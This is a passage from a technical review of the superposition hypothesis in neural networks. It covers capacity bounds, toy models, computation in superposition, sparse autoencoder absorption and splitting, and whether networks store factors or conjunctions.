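The constants in the second row depend on $\epsilon$, and the lower bound assumes that $\epsilon$ is greater than $\sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{m}$. Garg and colleagues also prove a version of the lower bound for features that are either on or off. This version still holds if each probe has an adjustable threshold and a ReLU, so the nonlinearity of neurons does not remove the quadratic requirement.

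As an example, take a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, and ask for every error to stay below 0.5.

| Features active at once | What follows |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Some arrangement of directions works for every combination |
| Up to 26 | With random directions, a combination chosen in advance works with at least 99% probability |
| 65 or more | No arrangement of directions and no set of linear probes works for every combination |

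The first row comes from Garg and colleagues' construction, for which $4k^2\ln m/\epsilon^2$ dimensions are enough. Their lower bound has an unspecified constant and gives no definite number here, so the last row comes from a cruder calculation. The inner products of every probe with every direction form a matrix with a million rows and columns. If each row is rescaled so that its diagonal entry, the feature's effect on its own readout, equals 1, the diagonal adds up to $m$. The matrix has rank at most $d$, so its squared entries add up to at least $m^2/d$. At least one matrix row therefore has squared entries that add up to at least $m/d \approx 244$, of which the diagonal entry contributes only 1.

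Let $s$ be the sum of the absolute values of the 65 largest other entries in that row, ranked by absolute value. No remaining entry can exceed $s/65$ in absolute value, so the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to at most about $s^2(1 + m/65^2) \approx 238\,s^2$. That total can reach 243 only if $s$ is greater than 1. In that case, 65 features with the right signs together produce a larger false signal than the feature itself does at full strength. With a stricter tolerance of 0.1, the same calculation rules out eight or more active features.

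This does not refute superposition, but it does mean that certain claims cannot all be true. Someone with good evidence for a million features in this layer, any 65 of which can be active together, would have to give up the idea that fixed linear probes always read them correctly. The obvious way out is that real inputs do not contain every combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, works out what happens if probes only have to succeed with high probability on a combination fixed in advance. For random directions and no noise, it is enough that

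$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The cost now grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$, which gives the middle row of the table.

Vompa tested the theory on simulated dictionaries, with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions and 40,000 trials for each setting. When failures were rare, a refined version of the estimate closely matched their frequency. These simulations check the mathematics. To test the hypothesis itself, researchers would have to predict a trained model's errors from the overlaps between its supposed features, and then measure those errors.

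Such a test would need a standard of success fixed in advance, because a researcher who chose the standard after seeing the results could defend almost any count. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that, for layers that detect whether several features are active together, the choice of a single threshold can decide whether the layer tolerates $m$ features or only $m^{1/4}$. For a million features, the smaller number would be about 32 if this asymptotic result held exactly.

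Limits on computation are tighter than limits on storage. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes on roughly $d^{3/2}$ features, and one by Adler and Shavit that comes close to $d^2$. Shi and colleagues report a ceiling of order $d^2/\log d$ for one family of on-or-off functions, under assumptions about the network's depth and parameters. A layer might therefore store exponentially many features but be able to compute far fewer new ones from them. This prediction is less obvious than the fact that many vectors fit in a large space.

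### Do the rescues make new predictions?

Defenders of the hypothesis have several replies to a failed test, some better than others. If pushing activations along a direction fails to have the expected effect, the direction may be contaminated. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that an experimenter estimates the direction from a limited set of examples, so other features that occur in the same examples can get mixed in. This reply can be tested, because examples that break up the co-occurrence should give a cleaner direction that works better. If they do not, blaming contamination again would be an excuse.

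Another reply is that the feature exists but nobody has found it yet. Without a limit on dictionary size, this reply can protect the hypothesis forever, because one can always train a larger SAE. To be useful, the reply needs an estimate of how large a dictionary would be enough, or a reason why the current method misses the feature. Vompa offers such a reason. A standard SAE computes its coefficients in a single step and so faces the limits of linear accessibility, but transformers can in principle decode features by repeated nonlinear refinement. If so, an SAE that refines its estimate in several steps should recover features that standard ones miss. Vompa built one and reports that it improves recovery.

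A defender can also reply that a feature is multi-dimensional, as the days of the week seem to be in models that arrange them in a circle. This reply is testable if it specifies the feature's shape, because moving an activation vector part of the way round the circle should then change the day in a predictable way. But if features may have any number of dimensions, the reply is empty, because a single $d$-dimensional feature can be the entire activation vector. That description fits every network, as does one with an atom for each data point.

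Prieto and colleagues defend ordinary superposition against this objection by arguing that correlations in the data can produce much of the curved geometry researchers observe. This can be tested, because changing which features occur together in training should change the geometry. They also accept that some directions encode a value, such as a coordinate, and don't satisfy the strict mathematical definition of linearity.

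The hardest reply to assess is that a feature is real and linear but people cannot understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a network's computation but that nobody could translate into human terms. They think interpretability research requires that there are not many important alien concepts, but they do not argue that this is true. Someone who uses this reply freely may therefore defend the superposition hypothesis but give up the main reason for studying it.

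Commenters on Smith's essay discussed whether the reply has any testable content. One suggested that "the strong hypothesis is false" and "the strong hypothesis is true, but people cannot interpret the features" differ conceptually but perhaps not empirically. This commenter had tested steering on many concepts and found that many did not respond well, which seemed to be weak evidence for the first possibility. Another asked whether any experiment could tell the two apart, even in principle. A third thought that this would first require a definition of "feature" that does not rely on human interpretation.

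Smith answered that an experiment could distinguish them. If researchers found a structure that clearly played a part in the network's algorithm but did not fit the description in terms of directions, that would count against the strong hypothesis, whether or not anyone could interpret it. He gave multi-dimensional features as an example, but conceded that one could probably accommodate them by adding enough complications. When a commenter proposed the nonlinear layers of a transformer as an obvious counterexample, Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading. But he said the toy-models work had suggested that these layers might instead approximately manipulate linear features, with everything else they do acting like noise.

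That last suggestion can be tested without labelling any features, by replacing the activation vectors with their SAE reconstructions and measuring how much the model's performance drops. If the hypothesis is true but the features are uninterpretable, a dictionary of limited size should still preserve performance. If the strong hypothesis is false, the dictionary should leave out something important. Smith is right that the two possibilities differ empirically, but only once the defender has accepted a limit on the dictionary.

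### The case for a research framework

Defenders can also argue that superposition is a framework of related hypotheses rather than a single claim to be judged true or false. Yao and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, and Prieto and colleagues find no consensus on its correct formulation. Such a framework can survive individual failures if it keeps leading researchers to findings they would otherwise have missed. Lakatos proposed this standard for research programmes, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish fitting known data from succeeding on new data.

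By this standard, the superposition hypothesis has had a substantial success. The toy-models work gave theoretical reasons to expect sparse, overlapping directions, which implied that a method like the SAE should recover meaningful ones from real language models. The method could easily have returned unintelligible directions, but researchers found many that people could understand. Despite his criticisms, Smith described this in the comments as genuinely great science.

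The success of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in finding interpretable atoms favours sparse directions over some alternatives. Principal component analysis, which does not look for sparsity, tends to produce directions that are harder to interpret. But the comparison is not quite fair, since an SAE has many more atoms and each accounts for only a tiny part of what the model does. People may also find rarely active directions easier to label. And SAEs trained on networks with random weights can return interpretable atoms too, so the prediction that SAEs will find such atoms now looks like a weaker test of the hypothesis than it did.

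## Do the toy models assume what they conclude?

Much of the theoretical case for sparse, overlapping directions rests on a toy model, a network small enough to examine completely and trained on artificial data. Elhage and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they knew every feature in advance. This makes their results unusually clear, but one objection is that it is hardly surprising for a network to preserve more features than it has dimensions when researchers give it a list of features and train it to preserve them all.

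### The 2022 model

Each input is a list of $m$ feature values, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$. A value is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, in most experiments independent of the others. A matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $m$ columns, where $d$ is smaller than $m$, compresses the list into an activation vector $x$. The transpose of the same matrix, followed by a ReLU, then tries to restore the list:

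$$x = Wa, \qquad \hat{a} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W a + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $v_i$ of feature $i$. The bias $b$ is a list of constants, which can supply an average value for a feature that the network drops or cancel small amounts of interference. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the average of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} I_i\,(a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2,$$

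where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. In one experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before.

Training can shrink a feature's column to zero, give the feature a direction at right angles to all the others, or let it overlap with some of them. Elhage and colleagues explain the trade-off by considering inputs on which only feature $i$ is active. If its value is 1, the loss is

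$$I_i\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert v_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle v_j, v_i\rangle + b_j)^2.$$

The first term is the loss from reconstructing the active feature inaccurately, and the sum is the loss from interference. With the ReLU and no bias, a negative inner product adds no loss. Without the ReLU, every nonzero inner product between features adds loss, and representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total.

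The results depend on sparsity. With five features in two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represents the two most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network represents the four most important features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five as a pentagon. Larger models, with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, produced triangles and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly a quirk of the model. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results, although the Redwood group found that the conditions for superposition changed considerably with the activation function.

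### What the experimenters supply

| Built into the model | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|
| The features are a fixed list of separate numbers | If two features always occur together, the network may store only a combination of them |
| No value is negative | Opposite directions stop working, because a negative value of one feature looks like a positive value of the other |
| The features are independent | Correlated features get perpendicular directions if there is room, and similar directions if there is not |
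| The features are sparse | With dense features, the network keeps at most $d$ of them |
| The loss counts every feature | Features of low importance drop out first |
| One matrix writes all the features into $x$ | A ReLU after this step makes features line up with neurons, but each feature still has one fixed column of weights |

The list does not include superposition itself. The same inputs and loss produce no superposition if the ReLU is missing or the features are dense, so the result is a real finding about training. However, the last row builds in two of the claims grouped under the hypothesis: that each feature has a fixed direction and that the contributions add up. The network cannot store a feature as a curve, for instance. The model is therefore no evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. It can only show how many features a network will store *if* it stores them linearly.

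### Two features in one dimension

The smallest version of the model has two equally important features, one dimension and no bias, so the matrix $W$ is just two numbers. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and both are 1 with probability $q$. There are three natural choices for $W$.

| $W$ | Output when only the first is on | Output when only the second is on | Output when both are on | Expected loss |
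|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, a dedicated dimension | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | $p$ |
| $(1, -1)$, opposite directions | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | $2q$ |
| $(1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2})$, the same direction | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | $p - q$ |

The first two rows repeat the comparison from the start of the report, except that the features may now depend on each other. Representing both features with the same direction gives a total error of ½ whenever exactly one feature is on, which happens with probability $2(p-q)$.

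If the features are independent, $q = p^2$, and opposite directions again beat a dedicated dimension whenever $p$ is below one half. But pointing both features the same way costs $p - p^2$, which is always less than a dedicated dimension and also beats opposite directions once $p$ exceeds one third. The network then reports that something is on without saying which feature it is. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found this regime when he solved a version of the model with continuous values, and called it the "confused feature" regime. (The one-third threshold is only approximate, because opposite directions of slightly unequal length do a little better than $2q$.)

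If the two features always occur together, so that $q = p$, a dedicated dimension still gives a loss of $p$ and opposite directions give a loss of $2p$, but a single shared direction gives zero loss. The activation is $\sqrt{2}$ when both features are on and 0 when both are off, so the output is always correct.

It is unclear whether this network stores two features or one. The experimenter lists two, their directions overlap completely, and a decoder recovers both values perfectly, so the network meets Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition. But a network trained on a single feature would have the same activations, up to scale, and there are more features than dimensions here only because the experimenter listed the same variable twice.

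Elhage and colleagues tried a less extreme case, with six features in three pairs. Both members of a pair were always active together, but at independent strengths. When the features were very sparse, the network arranged all six in a hexagon, with partners side by side. As the features became denser, each pair collapsed towards a single direction that recorded the sum of the two values but lost their difference. Because the two values can differ in this case, it makes sense to ask whether the network stores one number or two.

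Some of the model's assumptions are therefore harmless idealisations. Elhage and colleagues call their choice of a uniform distribution arbitrary, and one can replace it and see whether superposition still appears. The degree of sparsity is similar, though the details matter more than one might expect. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analysed a related model with independent features that average zero. As Shi and colleagues explain, features of intermediate importance can share dimensions in this model if

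$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^4]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]^2} > 3.$$

The level of sparsity at which superposition begins depends on how a feature's active values are distributed. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and its active values are 1 or −1 with equal chance, the ratio is $1/p$, so sharing requires $p$ to be below one third. If its active values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, sharing is possible up to $p = 0.6$.

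The list of features is a different kind of assumption, because the conclusion is about whether that list is longer than the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues note that when input features are independent and do not interact, we can confidently call a neuron polysemantic if it combines them. Text comes with no such list, and many of its candidate features, such as "dog" and "greyhound", depend on one another. Using the toy model to argue that a language model has more features than dimensions would be circular, because the argument assumes that text contains enough separate features. Prieto and colleagues have since trained toy models on more realistic correlations, and others have tested SAEs on toy data with composed features, but these researchers also chose the features themselves.

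### Overlap without a shortage of neurons

Random starting weights can put two features on one neuron even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity. They found that training strengthened these chance overlaps in small networks with at least as many neurons as features.

Such coincidences are common even when there are many more neurons than features. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron on average. In the basic version of their experiment, only one feature is active at a time, so $q = 0$ in the calculation above. Two features that use a neuron with opposite signs then have zero loss, so training to reduce the reconstruction error does not separate them. According to Shi and colleagues, noise or a penalty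 that encourages sparse activations can preserve this arrangement.

If the two features were sometimes active together, sharing would increase the loss, and training might use the spare neurons to separate them. So it is hard to say how often features in language models share neurons when others are spare. The result still shows that overlapping features do not by themselves indicate a shortage of dimensions.

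Training choices also affect how polysemantic neurons become when there are fewer neurons than features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn and colleagues (2022) found that many neurons became monosemantic if training started with a negative bias, but not otherwise. This did not increase the loss on their task. At least in this toy model, then, the numbers of features and neurons do not alone determine how polysemantic the neurons will be.

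### Storing features and computing with them

A useful network has to compute new features as well as store them, for example by detecting that "Michael" and "Jordan" have occurred together. In the basic toy model, the target output is the same as the input, so the network computes no new features.

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, using 40 neurons. Since $|a| = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$, the obvious method uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. With sparse inputs, the trained network handled more than 20 by sharing neurons between features. In one arrangement, a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_2)$ and adds half the result to the first output and twice the result to the second. If $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$, the first output correctly receives 1, but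 the second receives 4 when it should receive 0. Another neuron then pushes the second output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, objects that the computation in these early models is largely trivial. Their hidden layers are also narrower than their inputs, which makes it hard to tell whether a network is computing on features in superposition or has only compressed its computation into fewer neurons.

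A dispute over a later toy model shows how easily researchers can misinterpret such a model's results. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1. A network that computed 50 of these functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of $1/12$ (about 0.083) per active feature. The trained network reached about 0.06, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

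Bhagat and colleagues disputed this in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The original network embedded its inputs along random directions that were not quite perpendicular, and a connection around the neurons carried the embedded inputs directly to the output. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this was equivalent to training a simpler network on the target

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + Ma,$$

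where the matrix $M$ mixes the features slightly. Part of the task was therefore an unintended linear one. When they removed $M$, the advantage over the simple solution disappeared. It also disappeared when they trained a network with the mixing and then fine-tuned it without. Shi and colleagues point out that the published curves come from single runs without error bars, and that the full mechanism remains unexplained. Even so, removing the mixing was the right test, and the original interpretation failed it.

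Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the connection that caused the mixing. When trained on squared error, the network again computed half of the functions and ignored the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 approximately. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. In every pair of features the researchers tested, moving the first feature's activity pattern onto the second feature's neurons changed the network's strongest output to the second feature.

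The exponent matters because the fourth power strongly favours spreading the error over all the features. For example, if half of the outputs are wrong by 1 and the rest are exact, both the average square and the average fourth power of the error are 0.5. If all the outputs are wrong by 0.7, the average square is still 0.49, but the average fourth power is only 0.24. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. However, the experimenter's choice of loss determined whether it appeared on this task, and language models are trained with neither of these losses.

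Other researchers have designed networks by hand instead of training them. Hänni and colleagues (2024) constructed a layer that computes whether both inputs are on (their AND) for every pair of on-or-off inputs. Each neuron connects to a random selection of inputs and has a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the activations of the neurons connected to both inputs.

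For example, a network might have 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, where each neuron connects to each input with probability 0.1. There are 499,500 pairs of inputs, and a typical pair has about 100 neurons in common. If only the two inputs in a pair are on, each of their shared neurons has the value 1, so the average is 1. If only one input is on, the average is 0. If one input from the pair and one unrelated input are on, about a tenth of the shared neurons become active by mistake, so the average is about 0.1 instead of 0. The average still shows clearly whether both inputs in the pair are on, as long as few inputs are on at once.

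In the limit of many inputs, with a fixed number active, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs. The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, and the bounds are of little use for networks of realistic size. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion.

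Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, computing $m'$ features requires at least on the order of $m' \log m'$ parameters, because the weights must specify which output goes where. Specifying one ordering of a million outputs takes about 18 million bits. The number of dimensions needed to store sparse features grows only logarithmically, so going from one million features to two million raises it by about 5%, but more than doubles the minimum number of parameters needed to compute them. The bound applies to a network design that must be able to produce any ordering, so a particular useful function might need fewer parameters.

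Finding a computed feature inside a network does not show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues proved that some layers with random weights already contain the AND of every pair of inputs in readable form.

### What would carry the result over to language models?

The best defence of the 2022 model is that it proves superposition is possible, and this defence succeeds. If networks had been incapable of superposition, one could have dismissed the hypothesis. It helps that the experimenters chose the features, because otherwise nobody could check whether the network had stored them. Elhage and colleagues claimed little more than that superposition is possible, and wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

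To support the claim that real networks use superposition, "Toy Models of Superposition" points out that its toy models reproduce some features of real networks' behavior. In the absolute-value model, many neurons respond strongly to one main feature and weakly to several others. Researchers had already found language-model neurons that look interpretable at their strongest activations but respond to other things at lower levels. The resemblance is encouraging, but polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, so it is weak evidence for superposition without evidence about the number of features.

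The toy model fits a language model best at its output, where the list of features is given in advance. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, using one vector per token. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, so these vectors have to overlap. Training also directly rewards the model for predicting the right token. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and found that the loss of several language models fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted exponent of −1. Shi and colleagues consider this reasonable support for superposition in the output layer, but note that it does not explain what happens in the rest of the network.

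For the middle layers, researchers would need a list of variables that does not come from an SAE. They could get one by adding independent artificial facts to the training data, many more than the layer has dimensions, and controlling how often the facts occur together. The toy model predicts that facts which rarely occur together can share dimensions with little interference, and that readout errors rise as they occur together more often. If later layers made the corresponding mistakes, that would be evidence that the model both stores and uses those facts in superposition.

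## Does a network store combinations or factors?

The experimenter chooses the features in a toy model, but for trained networks it remains unclear whether to count combinations or their parts as features. A network that sees three colours and three shapes might have nine conjunction features, one for each combination such as "blue square". Or it might have a factored code, with three features for the colours and three for the shapes, and represent a blue square by activating two of them. With $a$ attributes of $k$ values each, there are $k^a$ conjunctions but only $k \times a$ factors. Five attributes with ten values each give 100,000 conjunctions or 50 factors. Fifty directions fit at right angles in a layer with 1,000 dimensions, so a factored network could store these attributes without superposition, while a network with a feature for every conjunction would need it.

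### Four codes for coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described four ways in which neurons might represent coloured shapes. Olah used them to separate two ideas, composition and superposition, that often go by the single name "distributed representation". In all four codes a neuron is either on or off. For four colours and four shapes, they work as follows:

- A *local* code has one neuron for each combination, like the sixteen-neuron layer discussed earlier.
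- A *compositional* code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so every object turns on two neurons.
- A *dense* code gives each of the 16 combinations its own arbitrary pattern across four neurons. Olah regards this as superposition, because 16 conjunction features share four neurons.
- A *mixed* code keeps colours and shapes apart, but the colours share neurons with one another, and so do the shapes. Neurons A and B together might mean green, and D and E together might mean square.

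The codes differ in how many of the 65,534 possible sets of coloured shapes a later neuron can select with a weighted sum and a threshold.

| Code | Neurons | Sets a later neuron can select |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 65,534 |
| Compositional | 8 | 6,900 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6,900 |
| Dense | 4 | 1,880 |

(The mixed code in the table has three neurons for colours and three for shapes. Three of the colours each turn on a different pair of neurons and the fourth turns on none, and the shapes work the same way.)

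Take the set "black circles and white triangles only". In the local code, a later neuron just gives those two neurons a positive weight. In the compositional code this is impossible. Let $b$, $w$, $c$ and $t$ be the weights on black, white, circle and triangle, and let $\theta$ be the threshold. The later neuron would need

$$b + c > \theta, \quad w + t > \theta, \quad b + t \le \theta, \quad w + c \le \theta.$$

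Adding the first two conditions gives $b + w + c + t > 2\theta$, and adding the last two gives $b + w + c + t \le 2\theta$. In the dense code, the answer depends on which patterns the combinations have. A later neuron can always pick out a single combination there, but Olah points out that it generally cannot select even a colour.

The compositional code has advantages that the table does not measure. A later neuron that responds to red will also respond to a red shape that never occurred in training. (If two objects are present at once, however, the code does not record which colour belongs to which shape.)

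### Why composition and superposition compete

A set of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ possible states. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, the neurons must distinguish $2^n$ combinations, so $n$ can be no larger than $m$. If only one feature can occur at a time, the same neurons can distinguish up to $2^m$ features, although reading them out then requires a nonlinearity. Olah therefore describes composition and superposition as two ways of using the same exponentially large set of states.

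Twenty neurons, for example, can store 20 features that combine freely or about a million that never occur together. If exactly two features are on at a time, the limit is 1,448, because that many features form just under $2^{20}$ pairs. Combinations that never occur leave states free for other features, which also helps explain why superposition needs sparsity. Because no object has two colours, the mixed code can fit four colours into three shared neurons, and a later neuron can still select every set it could select from the compositional code.

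The limits from this argument are optimistic because they depend only on the number of states, not on how hard those states are to read. The argument also doesn't imply that a network must use one strategy throughout. A language model could factor most attributes and still have a conjunction feature for "Michael Jordan", because facts about people called Michael and people called Jordan don't determine which sport he played.

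### Why a sparsity penalty favours combinations

Researchers might hope to settle the matter by training an SAE and checking whether its atoms stand for factors or combinations. But the SAE's objective is not neutral. Suppose a network really does represent a blue square as $x = v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}$, where the two directions have length one and are at right angles. An SAE can rebuild this vector exactly in two ways:

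$$x = 1 \cdot v_{\text{blue}} + 1 \cdot v_{\text{square}} = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The first way uses two atoms, whose coefficients add up to 2. The second uses a single "blue square" atom with a coefficient of about 1.41, so its sparsity penalty is lower. It also uses fewer active atoms, which matters for SAEs that cap the number of active atoms instead of penalizing their coefficients. With $a$ attributes, the coefficients of separate atoms add up to $a$, while a combined atom has a coefficient of only $\sqrt{a}$.

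*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with three colours and three shapes to show how a larger dictionary can match the network's own features less closely. An SAE with six atoms cannot give each of the nine colour-shape combinations its own atom, but one with nine atoms can.

Researchers have tested the effect in a toy network whose inputs each had one of two "colours" and one of two "shapes", each with a strength between 0 and 1. The network stored all four features in a plane, with the two colours pointing in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes along the other. SAEs trained on the network's activations mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for combinations of a colour and a shape, even when the two strengths were independent.

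Critics objected that the SAE receives only points in a plane, which do not reveal the axes the experimenters had in mind. This is right for the version of the experiment in which colour and shape always had equal strength, because all the points then lie on the diagonals and the combinations are the better description. One of the researchers accepted this criticism.

When the strengths are independent, the points fill a square whose sides line up with the original axes, so the data contain a hint about the factors. The penalty outweighs this hint because it favors atoms along the diagonals. If the strengths are uniformly distributed, the coefficients add up on average to about 0.94 for atoms along the diagonals and 1 for atoms along the axes.

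The comparison changes if a colour or shape sometimes occurs alone, since a vector along one axis needs two diagonal atoms. By the same calculation, the original features have the lower penalty once more than about 22% of inputs contain only one feature. In the experiment, SAEs found the original features more often when 75% of inputs contained only one, but still not reliably. The remaining failures must come from the training process, because the original features already had the lower penalty. An SAE is thus most likely to recover factors that often occur apart, and many attributes in text rarely occur that way.

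### Splitting and absorption in language models

When researchers enlarge an SAE, several more specific atoms often replace a single one. This is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues mention an atom for base64 text, an encoding of data as letters and digits, which split into three in a larger SAE. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes separate atoms for words that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L" in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Splitting alone is weak evidence of how the network represents these words. It might have one feature for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L", or a single feature for the letter and another for capitals.

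Chanin and colleagues discovered a less orderly kind of splitting, which they call feature absorption. It occurs when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". The SAE can then build the general feature's direction into the "short" atom and leave the "starts with S" atom inactive on that word. As with the blue square, this uses one active atom instead of two.

Chanin and colleagues first demonstrated absorption on artificial data with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four atoms recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rare features occur only when the common one did. The rare feature's atom now pointed along the sum of the two features' directions, and the common feature's atom stopped responding whenever the rare feature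 was active. So an SAE can fail to recover features even when they are linear, sparse and perpendicular.

The SAE's description of the data is exact and uses fewer atoms at a time, so one could defend it here. Whether it describes the network correctly depends on what later layers use. Chanin and colleagues tested this in Gemma by asking the model for the first letters of words. One atom seemed to stand for "starts with S" but was inactive on "short", where an atom for that word was active instead. The "short" atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the "starts with S" atom's similarity. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

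Removing the "short" atom greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first subtracted the probe's direction from the atom, removing what was left no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that Gemma uses a shared "starts with S" direction even for "short", as one would expect from a factored code, although the SAE had merged that direction into its "short" atom.

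Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds published by others, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. The evidence comes from a single spelling task, but the task was a good choice because the right answers are known. For most candidate features, nobody has a list of the inputs that should activate an atom.

### Taking atoms apart

Leask and colleagues first moved atoms from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated what the smaller SAE already had. Several of these duplicates each resembled more than one atom in the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were combinations.

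Leask and colleagues treated 49,152 atoms from an SAE for GPT-2 as data and trained a second SAE on them, with a dictionary of 2,304 vectors. The second SAE rebuilt each atom from an average of about four of these vectors. An atom for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into parts that stood for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with "E". They also gave a language model descriptions of an atom's parts and asked it to choose the matching atom from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

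These results undermine any attempt to count a model's features by counting atoms, but they do not show that the factors are few enough to fit without superposition. Leask and colleagues chose the number of factors themselves, and their choice of 2,304 is still three times the number of dimensions in that layer of GPT-2. The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. The rest might be error, or it might include something specific to Einstein that no list of his general attributes captures.

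### Exclusive-or: a test for extra terms

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two properties is true when exactly one of them is present. Testing whether a linear probe can detect XOR is a way to look for conjunctions without an SAE. If a network represents properties $a$ and $b$ only by adding two directions, the four possible cases form a parallelogram. A linear probe can then detect "both" and "at least one", but not "exactly one", for the same reason that a later neuron cannot select black circles and white triangles from a compositional code. A probe that succeeds on XOR therefore indicates that the activations contain more than the sum of the two directions.

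*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) describes experiments, mainly on the language model LLaMA-2-13B, in which probes for the XOR of two properties often succeeded, even when that XOR had no obvious use. The result surprised the experimenter, who had set out to prove the opposite.

The strength of the evidence depends on the probes' accuracy. If the four cases are equally common, a probe for "at least one" gives the right answer for XOR in three of them, so accuracy must exceed 75% to count as evidence that the network stores XOR. One commenter tried to replicate the result on another model and got over 90% for each property but no more than 75% for their XOR. Another commenter tested Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, and found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer and only at one point in training (step 16,000).

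Where the effect is real, there are several explanations:

- The network may compute useful conjunctions, from which XOR follows automatically. Since $a \oplus b = a + b - 2(a \wedge b)$, any network with a separate direction for "Michael Jordan" also makes "Michael or Jordan but not both" linearly decodable.
- It may compute many combinations early on because some of them could turn out to be useful in later layers.
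- The combinations may be accidental. If the same neurons or attention heads help to compute both properties, each property's contribution will change slightly when the other is present, and a probe in thousands of dimensions can detect small systematic changes.

A commenter found that even random layers of ReLU neurons can make XORs decodable, which makes the accidental explanation plausible. If that explanation is right, the factored description is approximately correct, with small correction terms that the network may never use. Telling the explanations apart would require removing the XOR component and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

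A network cannot make every XOR of a large number of properties linearly decodable. The number of possible XORs of two or more of $n$ properties grows like $2^n$, and a proof in the comments uses a theorem by Forster to show that decoding them all linearly takes at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough for at most 24 properties.

### Networks that learn factors by themselves

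The clearest evidence for factored codes comes from small transformers trained on data whose hidden structure the researchers know. Suppose a process with three hidden states produces a sequence of tokens. Someone who sees only the tokens can best predict the next one by tracking the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities are called a belief state, and since they add up to 1, two numbers specify it.

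If five such processes run side by side, there are $3^5 = 243$ joint states, and a belief state over all of them requires 242 numbers. But if the processes are independent given the tokens so far, each joint probability is the product of five separate ones, so five small belief states contain the same information in 10 numbers.

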